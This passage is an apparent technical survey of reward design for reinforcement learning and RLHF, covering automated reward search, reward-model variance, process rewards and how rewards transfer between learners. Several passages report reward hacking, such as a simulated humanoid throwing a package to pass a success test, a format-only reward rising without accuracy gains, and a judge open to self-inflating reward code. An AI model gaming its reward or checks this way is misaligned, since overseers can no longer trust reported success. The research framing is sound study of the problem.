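Lee and colleagues found that Eureka's agents often completed tasks in the wrong way. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka's reward taught it to throw the package instead. The language model could not detect this from success rates and reward statistics.

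Their system, RDA, also uses video to judge the agents. A model that handles both images and text (GPT-5 in their tests) first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards with a term for each subtask. After an agent has been trained on each candidate, the model reviews recordings of the agents and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. The candidate with the highest average score wins the round, and the model uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code. In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its chest. RDA responded by multiplying the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing with the chest no longer earned that reward.

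RDA ran 5 rounds, with 4 candidates per round on 12 robot-arm tasks and 8 per round on 4 humanoid tasks. Success is the benchmark's own test of whether the robot completed the task. Alignment is a rating by another model, GPT-4.1, of how well the robot's behaviour on video matched the instruction.

| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
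| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

RDA and Eureka performed similarly on the short arm tasks. On the humanoid tasks, video greatly changed how the robot behaved but not how often it succeeded. When Lee and colleagues added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, reviewing the recordings raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, far more than any other change.

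RDA depends on having many candidates. On the same two tasks, one candidate per round gave a success rate of 0.20 and eight gave 1.0. With eight, a single humanoid task takes 40 training runs of 10 million steps each. In a basketball task, RDA's reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring how to throw it, and hand-made rewards often fail in the same way.

Another weakness is that a language model can lose a part that worked when it rewrites the whole reward program each round. To address this, *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of named components and builds each reward as a weighted sum of some of them. The language model can add, delete or revise components. If every new version in a round does clearly worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

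The weights combine the language model's assessment with the correlation between each component and task performance during training. Assigning credit this way takes little computation, but it can credit a component that rose because the agent was improving, even if the component did not help it improve.

MLREF trained 81 candidates per task, in three separate searches of 9 rounds with 3 candidates per round. Liu and colleagues compared it, at about the same budget, with Eureka and with RF-Agent, which explores a tree of possible rewards. They scored seven tasks that they group as locomotion on a scale where 0 matches an agent with a sparse reward and 1 matches an agent with a hand-written one. On these tasks, MLREF averaged 3.29, RF-Agent 2.63 and Eureka 2.14. On ten tasks with two robot hands, MLREF averaged 0.71, RF-Agent 0.65 and Eureka 0.66.

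The results behind these averages are mixed. MLREF had the best score on only two of the ten hand tasks, while Eureka had the best on five. MLREF's higher average on these tasks comes mainly from lifting a pot and stacking blocks, and its block-stacking score of 0.31 varied by 0.24 between training runs. On Shadow Hand, one of the other seven tasks, MLREF scored 11.8, clearly worse than Eureka's 17.1.

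Liu and colleagues also tested MLREF with parts removed on three tasks. The reduced versions often chose rewards that scored well during the search but poorly in the final test, much like the rewards that won by luck in Metoyer's search. The full system was the only version whose highest-scoring reward in the search was also its best in the final test on all three tasks.

MLREF's search for a reward used about twelve times as much training as the final policy, because it trained each of 81 candidates for 3,000 epochs, while training a policy on the finished reward took 20,000. None of these comparisons with hand-written rewards tests strong mitigation, because they don't give the hand-written reward an equal budget for tuning. For a company, the relevant alternative to the search may be weeks of an engineer's time, which the experiments don't measure.

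### What does the search aim at?

Each of these searches improves whatever its scoring function measures. That was harmless in Fish-or-Bait, because the designer wanted fish and the score counted them. When a designer gives hints, it is less obvious which function captures what the designer wants.

One of BARFI's tests used a simulated running robot, with forward movement as the objective reward and a penalty for using force at the joints as the hint. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, the ordinary learners made no progress, but BARFI still learned to run. That is a success as measured by the objective reward. But a designer who adds such a penalty may really want the robot to save energy, and the objective reward would not show whether BARFI had dropped the penalty. BARFI keeps bad hints from interfering with the objective reward, but if that reward is badly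 chosen, BARFI would also keep good hints from correcting it.

The humanoid that throws its package is a similar case. The behaviour passed the benchmark's success test, so Eureka's loop had worked by that measure. RDA's judge instead scored the behaviour against a written instruction, which Lee and colleagues supplied because the benchmark had none for the humanoid tasks. In their formal statement of the problem, the scoring function is fixed and the best reward is the one whose agent scores highest. The reward program is then a means of training, while the instruction and the judge's reading of it represent what the designer wants.

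This makes errors by the judge more serious than errors in any single reward. RDA's judge receives the candidate's reward code and its values at each step along with the images, and is prompted to use those values as evidence of success. A program that registers firm hand contact too readily could raise its own score, and choosing the highest of 40 scores would favour such mistakes. GPT-4.1 gave the final ratings from only the videos and the instruction. Its rating on the package task rose from 0.30 to 0.68 during the search, so at least part of the improvement was visible without the reward values. But the judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may misread the same videos in the same way.

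## What makes a reward model a good teacher for a language model?

When a language model learns from rewards, they often come from another neural network, the *reward model*. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from where they started, limits this change. This process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the code. The score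 is the designed reward, while the objective reward is how good the answer really is, which nobody can write down exactly.

### Order and separation

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy leaves out something that affects how fast the language model learns. They call it *reward variance*:

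Var = Σ over y of π(y) [ r(y) − r̄ ]²

Here π(y) is the probability that the language model currently gives answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and r̄ is the average reward over the model's answers. Like the action gap, reward variance depends on how far apart the rewards are, but it gives little weight to answers the model rarely gives.

Suppose a model can give a good, a poor or a harmful answer to a prompt, with objective rewards of 1, 0 and −1. One reward model ranks the three answers correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards. Another gives clearly different rewards to the two likely answers but wrongly ranks the harmful answer above the poor one.

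| | Good | Poor | Harmful | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Flat reward | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0004 |
| Flawed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2225 |
| First update, flat reward | +0.0068 | −0.0015 | −0.0053 | |
| First update, flawed reward | +0.220 | −0.225 | +0.005 | |

The updates are for a simple learner that keeps one preference number per answer and changes it in proportion to π(y)[r(y) − r̄]. The flawed reward orders only two of the three pairs correctly, but it pushes the learner towards the good answer 32 times as strongly. Under the flawed reward, the objective reward at first rises about 34 times as fast, even though the learner is also pushed slightly towards the harmful answer.

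### The theorem

Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time t that it takes to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a given amount:

t ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, for the initial language model. C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and how strongly the network's parameters affect its output. The limit applies to both the objective reward and the designed one, however accurate the reward model is. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

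Earlier work showed that the slope of the training objective shrinks as the reward variance shrinks. Training could still start slowly and then suddenly speed up. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the slope can't steepen quickly.

Two more theorems cover learners that keep a separate number for each answer. In the first, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the objective reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good answer, y, a much higher reward than any other. The learner still has to write y occasionally, and the upper bound on training time grows as 1/π(y), where π(y) is the learner's probability of writing y.

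The second theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the learner. If a reward model gives 1 to one particular good answer and −1 to everything else, a language model that often writes that answer learns fast, but one that almost never writes it gets −1 nearly every time and has little to learn from. The second model would learn faster from a reward that singles out a good answer it writes more often.

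All three results assume exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates its gradients from a few sampled answers. Multiplying the rewards by 10 to remedy low variance makes the variance 100 times larger, but it also magnifies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling the rewards didn't change the pattern.

Some algorithms rescale each prompt separately. GRPO, a common method for training language models to reason, samples a group of answers and, in the form that *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives, computes

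A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the example above, with a large group, this division would reduce the flawed reward's advantage from a factor of 32 to about 1.4. The theorem is therefore most relevant to methods without this step. The division also magnifies any small errors the reward model makes among nearly equal answers.

### Testing it on real models

Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, to follow instructions. To measure progress without human raters, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the objective reward. They then trained five reward models on about 33,000 prompts from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. The five differed in how many of the prompts came with pairs of answers written by the language model rather than the dataset's own answers. For a sixth reward, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on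 half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt. They trained the language model on about 8,300 other prompts with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the spread of those rewards.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
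| Trained on the model's own answers only | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Objective reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattened objective reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

The objective reward rose much more slowly when training on the flattened reward than on less accurate ones. That case is artificial, since the flattened reward gives almost no signal on half the prompts. More strikingly, training on a learned reward model raised the objective reward faster for the first couple of epochs than training on the unmodified objective reward itself.

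After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the objective reward was 0.83 across the six rewards. The correlation was −0.40 for accuracy and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy. Six rewards are very few for a correlation, and the results were less clear in three variants with a smaller Pythia model, where the correlation was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39 for variance alone and 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73 for the average. The weakest correlations came from a variant in which the five learned reward models had nearly the same variance, so differences in variance could explain little.

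In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used each of four public reward models to train six language models. The table shows how much the objective reward rose for four of the six language models after one pass through the prompts. RewardBench is a widely used accuracy benchmark.

| Language model | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
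| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by Razin and colleagues | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best teacher for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and narrowly the worst for the other, though the two versions differ only in their earlier fine-tuning. The benchmark was still somewhat useful, because the reward model that scored highest on it was the best teacher for four of the six language models. The algorithm mattered too. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the Llama version for which it had been the best teacher, and all four reward models ended within 0.016 of each other.

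Other groups had already found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it teaches. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that training with moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse language model performance after training.

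Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *RewardBench 2*, training an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, with 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks started at 54.1, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to roughly 60. But results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different model than the learner, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. This supports the claim that the best teacher depends on the learner. It doesn't show that low variance caused the drop, since such a reward model may also be less accurate on the learner's answers.

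### A faster rise in the wrong reward

High reward variance makes a language model change quickly, but only an accurate reward model is likely to move it in the right direction. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six language models. Training Pythia-2.8B with it raised the score RM-Gemma-2B assigned by 0.583, the largest such gain among the four reward models, but raised the objective reward by only 0.094, the smallest gain.

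Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, passing through the prompts three times, the objective reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models and in some cases began to fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same pattern in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where optimizing an imperfect reward model too hard eventually lowered the score from a better one. Razin and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model usually reaches the same objective reward with less drift from the original model. Their case for variance therefore applies mainly to short training, which is common practice in RLHF.

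A rising reward does not show that the language model is improving. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily with both, but with one of them, the language model's performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward based only on the format of an answer rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

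The same worry applies to the objective reward in these experiments, because ArmoRM is also a neural network. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they used a different reward model as the objective reward, but they did not use human judges in either case.

Variance doesn't matter if the language model isn't being trained. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the reward models' benchmark scores and their best-of-N results.

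### When partial credit holds a model back

High reward variance at the start can also leave a learner stuck on a mediocre answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, studied learners that write a mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the first update is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The learner soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. Because nearly every answer then earns 0.8, the variance is close to zero and the learner barely improves.

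If the designer gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the learner moves directly toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Yet in this example the altered reward has a starting variance of only 0.04, compared with 0.54 for the original, so someone choosing between them by starting variance alone would pick the one that teaches more slowly.

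Shang and colleagues then tested partial credit on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at first, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, partial credit taught both constraints and the strict reward failed. If a model almost never meets every constraint, the strict reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which starting with partial credit and switching to the strict reward later did better.

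This research has not yet produced a reliable way to pick a good reward model in advance. Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors unlikely to do harm, and compared 13 reward models on four language models. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the rise in the objective reward stayed below 0.4.

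### Prompts that teach nothing

If an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that succeeds with probability p has a reward variance of p(1 − p). This variance is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Low variance is a bigger problem in small groups, where all the answers are more likely to get the same reward. When GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, this happens less than 1% of the time at p = 0.5, but 92% of the time at p = 0.01. Each reward then equals the group average, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

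*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests the extreme case by training a small model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

One remedy, dynamic sampling, generates answers to extra prompts and discards the prompts whose answers all get the same reward. As *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the model still has to write the discarded answers. That paper's method predicts each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeps those of intermediate difficulty. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts how randomly the model samples, so that prompts that had stopped giving a signal produce mixed results again. It reports better scores on mathematics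 benchmarks.

These methods may speed up training without changing the model's final performance. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts of useful difficulty. The model trained this way reached high accuracy sooner, but then levelled off, and the one trained with the ordinary method caught up.

Differing rewards are necessary for learning from a prompt, but they aren't enough. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often each prompt contributed to training with groups of eight. Prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

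### Rewarding progress under a second policy

A checker that looks only at the final answer can't separate two failed solutions, even if one was nearly right. *Process rewards* score each step instead. Earlier attempts to generate them automatically had improved on final-answer rewards by only 1 to 2%. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, and that a different policy, the *prover*, should be the one finishing the solution:

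A^μ(step) = chance that prover μ succeeds after the step − chance that it succeeded before

The score for each step is the prover's advantage for that step. The learner's own advantage would add nothing, since a policy-gradient method already uses it. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from any mistake, and a very weak one fails whatever the step, so both give nearly every step a score of zero.

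The prover can simply be the learner with several attempts. Suppose one step raises the learner's chance of success from 5% to 15%. With K attempts, a chance of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Attempts | Success before the step | Success after the step | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

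Setlur and colleagues prove that the learner's guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages over the steps the learner tends to take. This variance is similar to the reward variance of Razin and colleagues, but applied to single steps. The prover must also not disagree too much with the learner about which steps are good.

These rewards look like potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Such shaping doesn't change a policy-gradient learner's average update. Because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, their process rewards do change it, but the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

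They trained two sizes of Gemma, an open model from Google, on mathematics problems, using rewards from a network that predicts the prover's advantages. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15 for the 9-billion one, each gain over 7 points larger than with final-answer rewards. Training also took about a sixth as many iterations to reach the same accuracy, though this count leaves out the many partial solutions needed to train the predicting network.

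The smaller model was the better prover for both learners, including the one more than four times its size. Each learner overtook its prover within a few updates, but the fixed process rewards kept helping. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help further, but could not test this.

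## What happens when the reward meets a learner it was not designed for?

A reward is optimal only for a particular learner in a particular world. With a different learner, the old scores no longer apply, and the reward that scored best before may do worse than the plain objective reward.

In Fish-or-Bait, a fish is worth 25 worms but is much harder to get, and a reward designed for one lifetime can lower the score of a learner with a longer one. The best reward for a learner with 25,000 steps punishes eating fish. A learner with 50,000 steps and the same reward will keep eating worms and finish with about 2,000 points. With a reward designed for its own lifetime, it would learn to fish in about 12,000 steps and finish with about 2,800. (Both totals are rough estimates from the rates that Sorg reports.) Training longer on the wrong reward doesn't help, because the learner avoids fish more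 and more reliably.

A learner also scores poorly when its reward was designed for a longer run. The best reward for 26,000 steps punishes eating worms, so a learner given this reward and stopped after 12,000 steps would have almost no points, while one that ate worms would have about 480.

### What invariance protects

The new learner may be more capable than the old one, or it may use a different algorithm. The learner may also stay the same while its environment changes.

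A more capable learner is more likely to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, even if the designer did not intend it. In the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, for example, only an agent that fully maximises its reward stays at the intermediate state forever. Exact invariance removes this danger because the designed reward then has the same optimal behaviour as the original task.

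Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged whichever algorithm is used, but it may not speed up learning when the algorithm changes. Potentials that save a Q-learner thousands of steps may not help PPO, which usually evaluates an action using the rewards from several steps together. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that the intermediate shaping terms then cancel.

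Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, even in a new environment with different transition probabilities. But a potential that measures distance to the goal on the old map may lead the learner into a dead end on the new one.

These guarantees all concern the best policy, which a learner may never reach if its training stops early. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to chip layout, warns that when training is limited, heavy shaping can outweigh the real reward and steer the policy towards layouts that score well only on the potential.

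### Thousands of rewards and four algorithms

Booth and colleagues measured how often a reward that suits one learner also suits another. They call a reward *overfit* if it beats another reward on the learners the designer tried but does worse than that same reward across a wider range of learners.

Their test world was Hungry-Thirsty, again with one reward value for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each value was one of nine numbers from −1 to 1. They removed rewards that obviously favoured staying hungry, which left 5,196. They trained ten Q-learners on each reward for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps and counted the steps on which the agent had just eaten. They repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates.

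They also compared Q-learning with three methods that use neural networks: PPO and A2C, which are policy-gradient methods, and DDQN, which is a form of Q-learning. Training networks takes longer, so they used only 107 rewards here, all written by human experts. The table shows how closely the ranking of rewards under one learner matched the ranking under another. A value of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

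| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
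| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

The two policy-gradient methods agree most, though still weakly. DDQN and Q-learning share the same basic update but don't agree at all.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. Each score is an average of ten runs, and if many rewards perform about equally well, their order is largely due to chance. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best under a reward, so comparisons across discount factors don't measure learning speed alone.

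Booth and colleagues therefore retested the most extreme cases. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Across 1,000 further runs, Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed on about 94,000 of their 400,000 steps, while those with a discount factor of 0.99 were fed on about 13,000, too large a difference to be due to chance. The researchers also compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another. The reward fitted to the setting did significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

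### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To see what this process produces, they recruited 30 people with reinforcement learning experience from four American research universities: 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher.

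Each participant had an hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry-Thirsty. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while they worked. They had to train at least three agents and submit their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. They were paid $40, with another $10 for the ten best agents. The first 12 participants struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 had a four-by-four grid.

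Any of the available algorithms could learn the task from the objective reward, but 97% of participants changed it anyway. They tried about four different rewards each. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether that policy fed the agent as often as the best policy under the objective reward.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having just one of these needs, and 1 for having neither. This works if the food is near the water. On the longest route in the small grid, the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty during the nine steps it takes to arrive. The best policy under this reward is then to stay at the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 per step. The learner and the rules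 are the same in both layouts, so a designer who tested only the easier one would not see the problem.

The recordings suggest this happened because most experts (83%) set the reward values by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. An agent can collect a small reward on every step it spends in a fairly good state, so a sensible ranking of states can still produce bad behaviour.

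Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. They retrained agents on all these participants' rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They counted a submission as overfit if at least one algorithm achieved at least 20,000 more fed steps, out of a million, with a reward the participant had rejected. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit. One participant rejected a reward that gave DDQN about 138,000 fed steps and submitted one that gave it about 1,000.

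The figure of 68% may be too high. It again depends on averages of ten runs, and such averages can be unreliable. In another part of the study, the average for one reward with DDQN fell from about 232,000 to about 139,000 when Booth and colleagues ran it 30 more times. A gap of 20,000 can therefore arise by chance, and each participant's submission had several chances to lose. The test also ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had submitted, so it doesn't show that the final choice was better for those. The finding that 16 of the 30 rewards were invalid in the hardest layout is more secure, because it comes from comparing computed best policies, which don't depend on luck in training.

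Booth and colleagues, who studied only one small environment, advise designers to define the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm. Otherwise, comparisons between algorithms can be unfair. For example, if researchers tune a reward to their full system and then remove a component, performance may drop only because the reward no longer suits the system.

### Rewards that carried over

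Some designed rewards help learners they weren't made for. Zheng and colleagues learned a reward with one kind of policy-gradient agent, then gave it to other agents in a grid with three objects whose values changed from one life to the next. The reward also helped agents with four extra diagonal moves, Q-learners, and agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right. Policies carried over from earlier lives did badly when the controls were reversed.

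Zheng and colleagues explain that their reward depends on what happens to the agent, not on which action it chose. It also takes the learner's whole history as input, so it can respond to what each learner has already done, which a reward of four fixed numbers can't do. In this grid, it encouraged the agent to try the two promising objects in turn and then return to the better one.

Zheng and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Booth and colleagues, because the two papers asked different questions. Booth and colleagues asked whether the ranking of many rewards stays the same for a new learner, while Zheng and colleagues asked whether one good reward still beats the objective reward. A reward can beat the objective reward without being the best choice for the new learner. Similarly, a reward model can teach one language model well and another poorly.

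The evidence is mixed on whether a reward still works after the environment changes. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned in a simulated lunar landing task still trained a good policy after the researchers added wind. The reward found by search gives the agent credit for reducing four "needs", which fall when the agent sees something new, picks up an object, drops one or opens a door. It had helped in a new puzzle room but failed when Metoyer made a different change to the environment.

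Metoyer trained new agents in one of the original rooms and gave them an extra action that sets every need to zero. Using it at the start of an episode earns 0.64, the most this reward can give per episode. The average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 0.29 in the same room, with different random seeds.

Late in training, the agents used the new action on 8% of steps, less often than if they had acted at random, and the rest of their behaviour stayed close to random. A likely reason is that after a reset, the designed reward no longer gives anything for picking up the key or opening the door, so it stops guiding the agent.

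Metoyer's search could not have rejected the reward for this flaw, because the rooms it used had no such action. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, along with rooms that differ more in structure.

### Testing on several learners

A designer can apply the same advice to learners by choosing the reward with the best average score over several of them. In Fish-or-Bait, suppose the learner might have 25,000 or 50,000 steps. By the same rough arithmetic, it would score about 1,000 or 2,000 with a reward for worms, and about 970 or 2,800 with a reward for fish. Switching from worms to fish therefore lowers the score by about 3% at 25,000 steps and raises it by about 40% at 50,000. A designer who tested only the 25,000-step learner would choose the reward for worms, even though the reward for fish has the higher average.

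A reward can do well on average across learners and still do badly for one of them. A learner with only 10,000 steps would earn almost nothing with the fish reward, compared with about 400 for eating worms. Testing each candidate reward on five learners also takes about five times as much training as testing it on one.

### Ties and margins

Another remedy is to choose a reward that still works if the learner behaves slightly differently than expected. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) treat the designer as a *leader* who sets rewards and the learner as a *follower* who responds. Their main application is computer security, where a defender places decoys in a network to lure an attacker away from the real targets. The defender has a fixed budget of non-negative rewards and can add them only at the decoys.

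In a small example, one route leads to a target worth 3, and another passes a decoy on its way to a target worth 2. If the defender puts its whole budget of 1 on the decoy, both routes are worth 3 to the attacker. The usual method assumes that the attacker breaks this tie in the defender's favour, so it predicts a payoff of 1 for the defender. If the attacker takes the other route, the defender gets nothing. With a budget of 1.1, the defender could make the decoy route strictly better for the attacker.

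Wu and colleagues generalise this by looking for a reward that would lead to the same behaviour even if it changed slightly in any direction. They call the size of the change it can withstand its *margin*. If the defender only wants to lead the attacker to the decoys, such a reward exists exactly when the defender can get its best payoff without using the whole budget. The defender then gets that payoff however the attacker breaks ties, and even if the attacker misjudges the decoys by less than the margin in total.

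They also consider a follower that is only approximately rational. It maximises its reward plus τ times a measure of how random its choices are, so τ = 0 means perfect rationality. The leader's payoff is then at least

[ 1 − 2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ)) ] × best payoff

where |A| is the number of actions and b is how much the follower would lose by switching from a best policy to the next best one (counting only policies without random choices). With four actions, γ = 0.95 and b = 1, the leader is sure of 94% of the best payoff at τ = 0.001 and 45% at τ = 0.01. By τ = 0.02, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Halving b has the same effect as doubling τ, so near-ties are dangerous too.

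In two grids and a simulated network, Wu and colleagues compared the usual reward with the largest-margin reward. The columns for τ = 0.1 also give the best result the defender could achieve if it knew how irrational the attacker was.

| | Best payoff, rational attacker | Usual reward, τ = 0.01 | Largest margin, τ = 0.01 | Largest margin, τ = 0.1 | Best possible, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
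| Six-by-six grid | 0.433 | 0.335 | 0.429 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ten-by-ten grid | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.001 | 0.194 |
| Network | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 | 0.583 | 0.620 |

A margin prevented nearly all the loss when the attacker made small mistakes, but the results varied when the mistakes were large. In the ten-by-ten grid, the reward with the largest margin earned almost nothing, while a reward fitted to that attacker would have earned 0.194.

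The followers in this study already know their world and choose a little carelessly. A learner that hasn't yet discovered the goal must first find it, and the bound doesn't cover how long that will take. A margin also protects whatever behaviour the reward favours. If the reward punishes fishing, a wide margin makes it more certain that a new learner will avoid fish.

### Withdrawing the extra reward

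If the extra reward is only meant to help a beginner, the designer can remove it later. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) does this with a method called PIES. The learner keeps two tables, Q for the objective reward and Φ for the adviser's reward, and takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξ Φ(s, a)

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. The advice can be any reward. Since it never enters Q, the learner has nothing to unlearn when ξ reaches 0. The same paper found a flaw in an earlier method that turned arbitrary advice into a changing potential and was supposed to preserve the best policies.

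With a single table, the effects of the old reward last longer. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) proves that once a bonus has faded to zero, every fixed policy has the same return as under the objective reward, but notes that this does not erase the earlier training. A learner that trains on stored experience, kept in a replay buffer, may also keep using rewards it recorded before the old reward was withdrawn. Bahrpeyma lists replay buffers among the features of modern systems that can affect whether the guarantees hold.

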